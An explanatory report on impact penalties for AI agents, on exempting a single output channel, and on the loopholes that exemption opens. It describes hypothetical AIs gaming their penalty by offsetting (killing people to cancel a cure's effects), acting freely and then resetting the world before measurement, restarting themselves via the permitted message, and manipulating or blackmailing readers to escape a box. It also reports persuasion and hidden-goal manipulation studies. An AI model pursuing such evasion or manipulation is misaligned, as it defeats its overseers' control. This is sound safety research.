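# Exempting intended task outcomes from AI impact penalties, and the loopholes this opens

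## Why an impact penalty needs an exception for the task

An impact penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that lowers the agent's score in proportion to how much it changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed it because ordinary goals omit many conditions. For example, a powerful enough agent told to "filter the spam from this account" could do so by shutting down the internet. Designers could add the missing conditions one at a time (don't hurt anyone, don't imprison anyone), but the list grows with the agent's abilities and nobody knows when it is complete. Penalizing change of any kind avoids the need for a list, and researchers hope it is easier to define how big a change is than whether it is bad.

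*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research questions, calls an impact penalty an "impact regularizer" and describes a variant that gives the agent a limited budget of impact. Both are meant to make the agent prefer the ways of reaching its goal that cause the least disturbance.

The result people want from an agent is itself a change, and often a large one, so a penalty on every change also penalizes the intended result. Designers have therefore looked for exemptions, which are rules that leave some effects out of the penalty. But each exemption might also let an agent avoid the penalty for other, unintended effects.

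### A goal minus a penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the idea down as a formula. Both worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and they gave the AI this objective:

U = u − μR

The AI tries to maximise U. The function u scores how well it achieves its ordinary goal, such as curing a patient's cancer. R is the impact penalty, which grows with the difference the AI makes to the world. The scaling factor μ (the Greek letter mu) sets how many units of u it takes to offset one unit of R.

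Armstrong and Levinstein want u to be bounded, with a score near the maximum not too hard to reach. If u counted paperclips without limit, enough paperclips would outweigh any penalty, however large. If u instead reaches its maximum of 1 at a hundred paperclips, an AI that has made ninety-nine has only 0.01 left to gain, and even a modest penalty would deter it from conquering the world to make the last one.

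To measure the AI's impact, Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI never came on. To make that world possible, they send the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives and the AI starts, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off. Low impact then means that the world given X looks much like the world given ¬X. ¬X must be possible, but the designers can make it as rare as they like, because the probability of something given ¬X does not depend on how likely ¬X was. They would also seal the AI in a box to hide from people whether it is running, so that its mere presence does not make the two worlds differ.

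"Looks much like" still needs a definition, and at the level of atoms there is none to be had. Everything anyone does rearranges particles everywhere, forever. Armstrong and Levinstein answer with coarse-graining, which means describing the world only by the values of a long list of variables and treating two worlds with the same values as the same world. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and they expect to need millions if not billions of such variables. Write V(w) for the full list of values in a world w. One form of the penalty is then

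R = the maximum, over all w, of |P(V(w) | X) − P(V(w) | ¬X)|

R is the largest gap, across all possible descriptions of the world, between a description's probability if the AI came on and its probability if it did not. If the only variable were whether the Shanghai index rises on a given day, and the AI's presence moved the chance from 50% to 53%, R would be 0.03. The AI estimates the probabilities itself, and nobody has to measure the variables.

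Working with probabilities also handles chaotic effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and so tips a close election to Alice. The effect is large, but it was unpredictable, so Alice's chance of winning is about the same given X as given ¬X.

This R has two weaknesses. It is a difference between two probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1, although Armstrong and Levinstein say that R in general has no upper bound. Also, with billions of variables, any one complete description is extremely unlikely whatever the AI does. If an AI shifted the world from one set of a billion equally likely descriptions to an entirely different set of a billion, R would be only one billionth. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as an example and allow for softer versions. *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field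 by Naiff and Goel (2023), instead uses the expected largest gap in any single variable. That version does not shrink in the same way, but it counts ordinary random variation as impact.

### The penalty falls on the wanted result

Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and people ask a single low-impact AI to aim the laser that would deflect it. If the AI is not turned on (¬X), the asteroid strikes and the Shanghai exchange posts no closing numbers. If it is turned on (X), the exchange posts them as usual. Almost every variable on the list differs between the two cases. Armstrong and Levinstein note that low impact will stop the AI from doing the job. The formula does not distinguish differences people asked for from ones that would horrify them.

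An impact penalty can also cause a worse failure than refusing to act. Suppose an AI does cure cancer, because the score for the cure outweighs the penalty. Fewer people then die each year than in the ¬X world, and annual deaths are the sort of variable designers would put on the list. The penalty now gives the AI a reason to kill roughly as many people as the cure saves, since that would return annual deaths to their ¬X level. The AI would still keep the score for the cure. Undoing or counterbalancing one's own effects to lower the penalty is called offsetting. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning agents, mentions that an agent may either avoid its objective or achieve it and then restore the default outcome.

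The designers could try to write the longer lives into u, so that the AI loses score by cancelling them. Daniel Filan, host of the research podcast AXRP, asked Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who works on side effects, about a version of this fix. She agreed that specifying every good consequence of reaching a goal is hard, and said she had no good answer.

### Eggs and vases

On the same podcast, Krakovna described a side effect as an impact that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that has to get from A to B quickly, with a vase on the shortest path, and an agent that has to make an omelette. Without a penalty, each agent breaks something irreversibly, but the first could walk around the vase and take only a little longer, while the second cannot make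 an omelette without breaking eggs. The broken vase is a side effect because the task did not require it, and the broken eggs are a task effect because they are part of what the designers wanted from the task.

Intended effects are harder to separate from side effects outside simple household tasks. Longer lives are the reason for wanting a cure, but they aren't strictly necessary for finding one, since an AI could find the cure and then kill people to keep the number of deaths unchanged. Exempting only the effects necessary for the objective therefore works only if the written objective includes everything the designers wanted. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) traces the problem to objectives that leave some of this out. Designers usually reward the state that signals completion but not its consequences, because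 nobody can list them in all but simple tasks. The penalty then treats those consequences like any other disturbance.

### Why tuning the weight may not help

Krakovna and colleagues rely on the penalty's weight, β, which plays the same role as μ, instead of exempting the eggs. With the right β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the large reward for the omelette. If this worked in general, nobody would need an exemption.

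Tuning the penalty's weight worked in several of the researchers' own experiments, with simulated agents on small grids. They tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever scored best on a separate performance measure, which the agent never saw and which already encoded what counted as safe. Trying a bad value only used up some computing time. Designers of a powerful AI have no such measure and may not be able to try again after choosing a bad value.

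Cautious designers would start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it a little at a time until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein call this tuning the dial and do not trust it, because the designers could spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, and the next step could carry them past the safe range into dangerous behaviour. Lindner and colleagues add that a fixed step size might skip the safe range every time. Naiff and Goel point out that operators may also misjudge where the safe range ends, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that they do not.

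There may also be no safe range of μ. Suppose an AI can choose between doing nothing (u = 0, R = 0), a modest plan that does the job fairly well (u = 0.9), and a takeover of the world that does it perfectly (u = 1, R = 1). If the modest plan has an impact of 0.01, it scores best for any μ between about 0.1 and 90. But if the task is so momentous that the modest plan has an impact of 0.9, the takeover scores best for μ below 1 and doing nothing scores best for μ above 1, so the modest plan never wins outright. In general, the modest plan can win only if it earns more u per unit of impact than the takeover does, which is difficult when the point of the task is to change the world. The asteroid task is worse still if deflection alone pushes R to its maximum of 1, because taking over the world as well then adds nothing to the penalty.

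Armstrong and Levinstein reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Even a small useful act may become news, and people may respond by changing economic policy or the course of AI development. If the AI can predict such reactions, then every visible act has a large impact, and the AI can avoid one only by doing nothing.

Measuring the wrong thing has a similar effect. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, whether that waste is harmless oxygen or poison. If the penalty has a high weight, the AI shuts the plant. If the weight is lower, it may choose the reaction that releases the least waste, even if all of that waste is toxic. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes the same kind of problem in a simulated house with a battery-powered toy train. The penalties on two agents counted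 putting a battery in the train as a side effect. Those agents solved the easy version of the task only when the weight was small, and could not solve the hard version.

Recent work with language models shows the same trade-off. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents received requests for favours, some of which would harm a team that was not present. A penalty on the harmful favours cut the rate of harm among them from 43.9% to 24.1%, but also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty reduced help even though it targeted harm, which is much narrower than change in general.

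Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty's weight during use, raising it after observed losses and lowering it after safe actions. They prove that the long-run rate of losses settles at or below a chosen target. This improves on guessing a weight when people can notice and survive the mistakes, but it helps less when the first loss is catastrophic.

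In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with a penalty and no reward for the outcome, and success fell to zero in every run. They call this the inaction trap. Their remedy keeps the reward for the outcome and penalises only specific bad moves that do not decide whether the task succeeds, such as running a destructive command, so completing the task is never penalised. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, this cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The small model solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the results are weak evidence of how the penalty would affect a capable agent's success rate.

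That is the move Armstrong and Levinstein recommend once the dial has failed. Designers cannot list the harms they fear, but they usually know quite well what good they are after, and can permit it specifically. The proposals for doing so differ in what they let through:

- An exempt output channel takes the content of one designated message out of the comparison between X and ¬X, so that the penalty covers only the AI's other influence.
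- Designers can instead exempt whatever goes with an announcement that the task succeeded, and compare the AI's world with worlds where the same success came about without it.
- A counterfactual oracle answers questions and earns its score only when a rare random event has deleted the answer before anyone read it.
- Two AIs can share a high-impact task if each counts its impact only in the worlds where the other is off.
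- The broadest rule exempts everything that follows from the finished task.
- In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, a stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that completed work becomes part of the background.
- Path-specific objectives credit the agent only for effects that travel along causal routes the designers chose.
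- Whitelists and written task scopes spell out the permitted changes.

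## Exempting one output channel

Armstrong worked out the exemption for a single message in a 2013 post called *Reduced impact AI*, two years before his paper with Levinstein. In his example, a comet is heading for Earth. Governments have built a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise it, but they lack the data to aim the laser, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI can move about, is not seriously contained, and has only the crude goal "save all humans". Armstrong wanted a penalty that would make this AI hand over the coordinates, do nothing else, and switch itself off.

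His previous design could not have delivered any coordinates. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, from earlier the same year, put the AI in a box inside a chaotic cloud of antimatter and had a bomb destroy everything in the box after an hour. The AI could build a paperclip in that hour with almost no effect on the later world, but the explosion would destroy the paperclip too, so the new design had to let one thing out.

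### Looking for traces of the AI

The 2013 design measures impact by detectability. Suppose that fifty years from now, investigators analyse the whole world and the surrounding solar system with the best computers available, and still cannot tell whether a man called Mr Y ever existed. Then Mr Y had very little impact. Human investigators would be a poor test for a superintelligent AI, which might hide its traces from them or kill them all. Armstrong therefore uses a hypothetical examiner, a smarter version of the AI itself with almost unlimited memory and time. The AI cannot run this examiner, but Armstrong assumes that it can sensibly estimate what the examiner would conclude.

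The examiner looks at a slice of the future, which contains everything that exists fifty years from now, in a layer one metre thick. Nothing can get from today to a date sixty years away without crossing that layer. Call the information in the slice S. It consists of the position and velocity of every particle, slightly blurred. Without the blur, an unlimited examiner could run the laws of physics backwards and would always find the AI. The AI then estimates this ratio:

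P(S | X) / P(S | ¬X)

The ratio is how many times more likely the data would be if the AI had been turned on than if it had stayed off. Both probabilities also account for background knowledge about the world before the switch. A ratio of 1 means the data are no evidence either way. If a certain kind of wreckage on Mars would turn up in 50% of futures with the AI and 1% of futures without it, finding the wreckage gives a ratio of 50. The AI chooses the action for which it expects the lowest ratio. It can keep the ratio low by staying in its sealed room, because after an hour the designers overwrite its memory and shake the room vigorously, which leaves almost no trace of it.

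An examiner this good might still detect the AI every time, however little it did. *Reduced impact in practice* (Armstrong, 2014) describes a solution that Armstrong worked out in November 2013 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI. The examiner is given random samples from the slice, and impact is judged by how much data it needs to detect the AI. It would need very little if the AI had turned the universe into paperclips. It would need far more to detect a computer that had spent a while calculating digits of e in a shielded room before someone deleted the program. The AI counts as low-impact if the examiner would need as much data to reach a likelihood ratio of 90 to 1 about the AI as about that computer.

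Armstrong noticed that the AI could cheat by finding out whether the other computer had run and broadcasting the answer across the universe. The AI and the computer would then be equally easy to detect. He tentatively suggests fixing this by ignoring any evidence about the computer that is also evidence about the AI.

Armstrong and Levinstein drop the second computer. Their R is the smallest fraction of the slice at which the examiner's expected ratio, or its inverse, exceeds 10. As printed, this formula is backwards. An AI that fills the galaxy with factories can be detected from a tiny fraction of the data, so it gets a tiny R and a smaller penalty than an AI that does nothing. Using one minus the fraction would fix this.

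### Adding the message to both sides

Armstrong calls the bare test "a very complicated way of doing nothing". Giving the AI a goal as well does not help with the comet, because a living Earth fifty years later is overwhelming evidence that the AI came on. So he adds the message, O, to what the examiner already knows:

P(S | X, O) / P(S | ¬X, O)

The examiner now has the coordinates before it looks for traces. Earth's survival is no longer a clue, because a laser crew with those coordinates would have hit the comet wherever the coordinates came from. A copy of the AI running on a distant server would still be a clue and raise the ratio.

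Armstrong and Levinstein make the same change to the penalty that compares long lists of variables, V(w), such as the air pressure in Dhaka:

R = the maximum, over all w, of |P(V(w) | X, O) − P(V(w) | ¬X, O)|

The exemption changes the baseline from a world without the AI to a world without the AI in which the same message arrived anyway. The message's effects then occur in both the actual world and the baseline, so they cancel out.

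This also removes one motive for offsetting. Armstrong first proposed an impact penalty in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. Yudkowsky objected that an AI under such a penalty would use enormous power to cancel its own effects. In his example, an AI answers "yes" to a mathematical question, and seeing the answer makes someone sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out and destroys Florida, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can. Krakovna and colleagues later saw a harmless version of this in simulation, when an agent took a vase off a conveyor belt and then put it back. If O is on both sides of the comparison, the sneeze happens in both worlds, and the AI has no reason to undo its effects.

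The exemption does not cover effects that reach the world through other channels, such as heat from the AI's circuits. If such effects are chaotic, they barely count. Paul Christiano, who had helped with the post, also pointed out to Yudkowsky that the AI can always do nothing, so it will not launch a huge project to cancel its effects if the penalty for the project outweighs the value of the goal. This assumes that the penalty reliably counts the project.

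### A message typed by noise

The comparison requires a possible world in which the AI stays off and the message still arrives. If the wire were always silent when the AI was off, probabilities conditional on such a world would be undefined. Armstrong therefore connects the wire to an excited, noisy gas, whose random fluctuations type out a message if the AI does not turn on. Armstrong and Levinstein require only that some alternative system produce a random message.

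If the coordinates take up 64 bits, the gas will type them about once in 18 billion billion attempts. This rarity alone is not a problem, because the calculation takes the message as given and covers only what happens next.

The noise also makes people less likely to start the AI in the world that was supposed to lack it. If the AI failed to start, people would probably just try again, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, but a crew that has just received usable coordinates has less reason to.

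But the rarity does matter when the AI has to work out how the message came about. Daniel Dewey, a researcher who had written on how agents could learn what to value, pointed this out to Armstrong. Suppose the start signal fails, yet perfect coordinates arrive. The natural conclusion would be that the AI had come on some other way, perhaps because a cosmic ray had struck the circuit, rather than that the gas had typed them. Suppose, for illustration, that a cosmic ray would start the AI once in a trillion times. That is about 18 million times more likely than the gas typing the right 64 bits. The baseline would then almost certainly contain a running AI. If that AI would escape, the examiner would be comparing one escaped AI with another, and the AI would incur no penalty for escaping.

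Armstrong's remedy is to replace O in the switched-off case with Õ, which means the same message, typed by the gas and by nothing else:

P(S | X, O) / P(S | ¬X, Õ)

The formulas in the 2015 paper have a plain O on both sides, so they need this correction too.

One commenter on *Reduced impact AI* doubted that Õ is enough for longer messages. The chance that noise types a particular 100-byte message is about 1 in 10²⁴¹. Almost any explanation in which something steered the gas is more likely, including that the AI is living in a simulation. Õ specifies only that the gas typed the message, not that it did so by luck. An AI that calculated its impact in such a world might decide that the world outside its room was not real and that it could safely destroy that world. The commenter suggested specifying that the noise had no systematic cause, but did not know how to formalise that condition. The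 other suggestion was to keep messages very short by splitting a question with an n-bit answer into n questions with one-bit answers. This is easier to do, and noise produces the right bit half the time.

A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* had earlier proposed a version without noise, in which the AI predicts what would happen if a program replaced it, ran a billion empty instructions and then printed the AI's own answer. The designers stipulate the source of the message, so the AI has nothing to infer about cosmic rays or steered gas. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that designers could use counterfactual suppositions instead of ordinary conditional probabilities, but set the option aside for simplicity. The advantage of the noisy gas is that ¬X is an ordinary physical event, so an AI that understands physics can work out its consequences without imagining a swap that could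 never have happened.

### The comet with numbers

The probabilities in this table are invented. The list of variables allows only three descriptions of the world fifty years later, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Case | Comet strikes | Ordinary life goes on | AI runs the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI off, no message | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| AI off, gas types the right coordinates | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| AI on, sends the coordinates and stops | 1% | 99% | 0% |
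| AI on, sends the coordinates and escapes | 0% | 5% | 95% |

Without the exemption, the baseline is the first row. If the AI sends the coordinates and stops, the largest change from the baseline is in the chance of a strike, which falls from 98% to 1%, so R = 0.97. If the AI also escapes, the largest change is still in the chance of a strike, which falls from 98% to 0%, so R = 0.98. The penalty is almost the same whether the AI stops or takes over the world.

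With the exemption, the baseline is the second row. Sending the coordinates and then stopping gives R = 0, because the crew fires the same laser at the same point in both cases. Escaping gives R = 0.95, the difference in the last column.

The exemption also solves the problem of setting μ, the weight on the penalty. Let u be the chance that the comet misses, so that doing nothing earns 0.02, sending the coordinates earns 0.99, and escaping earns 1, since the AI can then make certain of the comet. Without the exemption, sending the coordinates, which is the plan people want, never scores higher than both alternatives at any μ, just like the modest plan for a momentous task. With the exemption, it scores highest for every μ above about 0.011. In practice the plan would still have some impact, but if its R were 0.001 instead of 0, it would score highest until μ reached about 970. Designers could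 choose a μ in a range that wide even if they knew almost nothing about the right weight.

These results depend on the crew behaving the same way whether the AI or the gas produced the message. If the crew could see that the AI was off, they might not fire, and the two worlds would differ even for a well-behaved AI, which is one reason the room is sealed.

### What the exemption promises

Armstrong says he has mainly built a "no back channels for action" AI, rather than a reduced impact AI as such. The penalty is supposed to stop the AI from influencing the world by any route other than the message, but it doesn't limit the message itself. If the AI picked coordinates that broke the comet up and dropped a large piece on a city, R would still be 0, because the same coordinates typed by the gas would have destroyed the same city. Armstrong and Levinstein title their section on this method "Unsafe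 output channel", and write that the output "can still be very dangerous".

The design also requires that people learn nothing useful about the AI except through the channel. Otherwise the news that it had worked, which might set off a rush to build more AIs, would count as impact, and the AI would have a reason to suppress it. The comet case meets this requirement automatically, because people infer that the AI worked from the fact that they are alive, and they are alive because of the coordinates. In other cases, designers could add more to the channel. Armstrong considers a video feed of the AI at work, or even the optic nerve of a person watching it, though he warns that filming the AI is not safe. Each addition exempts another route by which the AI can influence people. He also suggests reducing the penalty for effects through the channel instead of removing it, but does not develop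 the idea.

Another commenter asked why people shouldn't just lock the AI in a box with one wire coming out. Armstrong conceded that there was currently little difference between a really well boxed AI and this one, but he thought the idea might develop further. A physical box has to block whatever the AI thinks of, including signals sent by sound or radio waves and the use of physical laws that nobody else has discovered. The penalty gives the AI itself a reason to close off those routes, and a cleverer AI should close them off better. That advantage disappears if the AI can find an action that the penalty does not register.

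### Running free for 49 years

The examiner looks at a single moment, fifty years away. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* objected that the AI could therefore do anything for 49 years, then spend the last year restoring everything to the state it would have been in without the AI.

Armstrong replied that the AI would have to fool an intelligence greater than itself. It would need to move materials back to where they would have been, recreate 49 years of art and engineering, and make new people with false memories. Light that left Earth in the first year would be about 49 light-years away by the time of the slice, still within the region the slice covers, and the AI could not overtake it. The AI could surround the solar system with mirrors to catch the light on its way out, but then it would have to hide the mirrors. Armstrong would also blur the data less at greater distances from Earth,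 to make such traces easier to find.

The same commenter worried that the AI could nudge the future in ways too subtle to show up at fifty years, for example by changing the odds of later AI development. The commenter proposed a second slice at sixty years, and Armstrong suggested one thick slice covering the whole interval. Moving the slice closer would also give the AI less time to act unconstrained. Armstrong had chosen fifty years so that all traces of the room's contents would be gone by then, and said that the slice could move closer if the room were destroyed more thoroughly.

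The commenter then found a way around the light. The AI could choose coordinates that break the comet into a dense cloud of dust around the Earth, hiding the planet from the rest of the universe for 49 years. The AI would then have to restore only the Earth. Armstrong called this an interesting thought and said he would have to consider it more. The problem is serious because the dust cloud is an effect of the message. The gas would have caused the same cloud by typing the same coordinates, so the penalty ignores the cloud, and the AI can use it to hide things the penalty was meant to catch. The promise of no influence outside the message therefore depends on what the message is allowed to do.

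The list of variables resists the reset better than the single slice does, provided the designers specify when each variable is measured. An AI that has to match the Shanghai exchange's closing numbers on every trading day for fifty years gains nothing by restoring them only in the final year. Armstrong and Levinstein say their list is meant to catch a powerful AI before it makes sweeping changes, because afterwards it could set the variables to any values it liked.

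### Fixing what the symbols refer to

The formulas also work only if the AI connects their symbols to the right things in the world. X must refer to the arrival of one signal on one wire, and Õ to the activity of one body of gas. The AI must also recognise itself as the AI that X started. When a commenter warned that it might not, Armstrong agreed that the symbols must be properly grounded, "or else the whole method fails".

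The variables in V(w) can be defined much less carefully. If the designers define the Shanghai closing numbers badly, Armstrong and Levinstein expect the millions of other variables to make up for it. But there is only one X and one Õ, so nothing makes up for a mistake about either. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry about the part of the AI that estimates probabilities, because the AI calculates its own penalty. If the designers define that part as whatever a particular machine outputs, the AI could alter the machine. Armstrong and Levinstein want an abstract definition instead, but admit that it may not always be clear how an AI defines its own estimator.

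A commenter described how the AI might use the channel to conclude that X never happened. Suppose the AI can see its own output, and decides to send a certain extremely unlikely message only if it does not see that message on the wire. If it sees the message, it might conclude that the gas produced it, that X never happened, and that the penalty does not apply to it. Armstrong answered that this sounded like anthropic reasoning, in which an agent draws conclusions from the fact that it exists. He had banned the AI from reasoning that way so that it could consider worlds in which it never ran.

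In the commenter's second version, the AI sends coordinates that point the laser at the AI's own start wire, past the place where the gas can block the signal. The laser switches the AI back on, and the restarted AI can regard itself as a different one that X did not start and the penalty does not bind. The ban does not obviously help, because the restart is a physical event and not a conclusion the AI has persuaded itself of. The penalty on the first AI does not prevent the restart either, because the same coordinates typed by the gas would also have started the AI. The restart therefore happens in both worlds and adds nothing to R.

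## How much influence a permitted message can carry

An AI that restarts itself by aiming the moon laser at its own wire needs only the coordinates its designers let it send. The penalty does not limit this message, so the remaining danger depends on what an AI could do with the message alone.

### What one message could do

The AI could influence whoever reads the message. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) argue in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, might escape even a perfect box by manipulating its users. It could pretend to be benevolent, blackmail or bribe them, or give answers whose subtle consequences lead to its release. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions has another reason to influence its readers. If it predicts that a share will rise, investors may bid up the price and make the prediction true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*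 (2021) adds that an oracle with a lot of freedom in its wording may well choose words that make its answer come true.

A message could also contain something its readers don't notice. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the risk of an AI "sneaking something dangerous into the coordinates". A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested that the AI could hide a signal for a much later AI to find. Armstrong replied that this requires a dangerous later AI, which would be very bad anyway. His reply does not cover hidden instructions that an ordinary computer would carry out.

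Even a correct answer can do harm. If people ask for the design of the moon laser as well as its coordinates, the design could work perfectly and still include control software that obeys anyone who knows a certain code. The commenter who suggested the hidden signal also raised the possibility that the coordinates could drop part of the comet on a city. Armstrong did not see what an AI with the goal of saving humans would gain from that. One reply was that some people can argue lucidly that destroying a particular city would benefit humanity as a whole.

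The impact penalty is zero in all these cases, since the gas could have typed the same message.

### A bound on the message's influence

Armstrong does not quantify this danger, but his design implies a number. The derivation below is original to this report.

Suppose the message is n bits long, the gas types each of the 2ⁿ possible messages with equal chance, and the penalty perfectly blocks every other route of influence. Then, for any given message, the chance of any later outcome is the same whether the AI or the gas sent it. Let E be an outcome, such as the AI's release, and let p be the chance of E after the message that makes E most likely.

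- If the AI is on, the most it can do to bring about E is to send that message, so P(E | X) ≤ p.
- If the AI is off, the gas types that message with probability 1/2ⁿ. Other messages might lead to E too, so P(E | ¬X) ≥ p/2ⁿ.

Together these give

P(E | X) ≤ 2ⁿ × P(E | ¬X)

With an n-bit message, the AI can make an outcome at most 2ⁿ times as likely as it would be if the AI stayed off and people received a random message. If the AI must choose from a list of N permitted messages, the factor is N. The table applies this bound to an outcome that has a one-in-a-billion chance with the AI off.

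| Channel | Possible messages | Highest chance with the AI on |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten options | 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 20-bit coordinates | about 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| A page of text (3,000 characters of 8 bits) | about 10⁷²²⁵ | 100% |

The bound allows a page of text to make an outcome certain unless that outcome had less than a 1 in 10⁷²²⁵ chance with the AI off. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so the bound gives no practical guarantee.

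The bound also weakens if its assumptions fail. If the AI can shift the chance of E by 0.001 through other routes, the ceiling rises by 0.001. With ten options, this shift would matter far more than the message. If the gas types some messages less often than others, the factor becomes one divided by the chance of the rarest message. And n has to count everything the AI can vary. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* warned that the AI could encode extra information in the length of the pulses on the wire. If an AI choosing among ten options can also answer at any second within an hour, it has 36,000 possible messages.

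### Every permitted message has to be acceptable

The bound applies to good outcomes too. If only one setting of the 20-bit coordinates hits the comet, random typing by the gas will hit it about once in a million attempts. An AI that does so every time makes a hit about a million times more likely, which is the most the bound allows. A channel wide enough for this is also wide enough to pick out a single disastrous setting. If one setting in a million destroys a city, the AI could choose it every time, while random typing would almost never produce it.

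The designers have to be willing to receive any message in the permitted range, even if most are harmless. The penalty is zero for all of them, so the AI's choice depends only on its goal u, which the designers did not trust in the first place. If there are ten possible messages, they can consider each one. If there are a million possible coordinates, they could write a rule that rejects any line of fire passing near the Earth and test it in simulation, but nobody has a comparable rule for pages of text.

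One commenter thought that defining the safe range for a given problem might be "AI-hard", meaning as difficult as building a human-level AI. If the range is too wide, the AI can use the message to pursue its goal without limit. If it is too narrow, no permitted setting hits the comet. The comet then destroys everything whether or not the AI was on, so the penalty is zero and the AI is useless. The commenter doubted that some requests have any safe range, such as "Build me an FAI" (a friendly AI, whose goals are good for humanity) or a request for how to build and aim the laser within twelve months. Armstrong answered that for the comet it was enough to define O as the output of one wire and make sure people learn nothing useful any other way. This definition specifies where the message comes from but not which messages are safe.

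### How persuasive free text already is

The bound does not limit free text, so the text's influence depends on how readers respond. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this for current language models in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

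Compared with the control group, the AI moved people about 13 points, while ordinary paid participants moved them 4.7 points. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points, even though they had picked the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

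The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers also tested the AI at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It lost its 4-point lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching, but it still moved people nearly 10 points. Shortening its replies by about four fifths and slowing them down removed less than a third of its effect. A 55-word reply still holds over 2,000 bits, so the bound would not constrain it.

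Armstrong's channel carries a single message with no replies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from tests of 19 models on 76,977 people. In two comparisons, a conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. These figures imply that the message alone moved people about 7 points, which is most of a conversation's effect. A rule against false statements would not remove this influence. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Persuasion rose mainly with the number of checkable claims, whether or not they were true.

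Changes of opinion are also a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations with the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures.

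These experiments used paid volunteers and small requests. Someone guarding a dangerous AI would face a much larger request and would probably be more suspicious. The effects also fade. In the comparison with debaters, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But an AI trying to get released may need to persuade only one reader for a few minutes, so fading offers little protection.

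A filter that blocks visible manipulation but permits other persuasion might leave most of a model's influence in place, at least on policy. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro hidden goals in chats about public policy, finance and health with people in Britain, the United States and India. In the policy chats, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30% of its replies when told to, and in 9% when given only the hidden goal. Yet both versions changed people's views on policy about equally often, and more often than one-sided information cards did. The results varied by subject, and in health the version with only the hidden goal strengthened existing views less often than the cards did.

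Warnings did better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tested an interface that pointed out an AI's manipulative tactics to people during a chat. People who saw the warnings moved 3.3 points towards the belief the AI was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people who did not. But such warnings work only for tactics the interface can recognise, and a much more capable AI might use others.

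### Restricting the message

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, an oracle chooses one output from a set. At least one output leads to its escape and earns it the highest possible reward, so any intelligent oracle will choose such an output. They therefore propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can't write free text and can choose only from a list L of answers that the designers believe are safe. In the strictest version, it answers one question with yes or no. For more general answers, the designers could estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit only shorter ones.

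The list also helps to define the question. Suppose L names the companies on a stock exchange, and people want to know which share will do best next week. The oracle's reward for answer o is then

reward = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With ten companies, the best choice earns 1, the second best earns 8/9 and the worst earns 0. The oracle can also help with questions that are harder to mark. To find the most promising of several research projects, people could fund the oracle's choice and one chosen at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. That judgment can be entirely subjective.

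A low-bandwidth oracle's answers can still be self-fulfilling because people read all of them, whereas a counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it.

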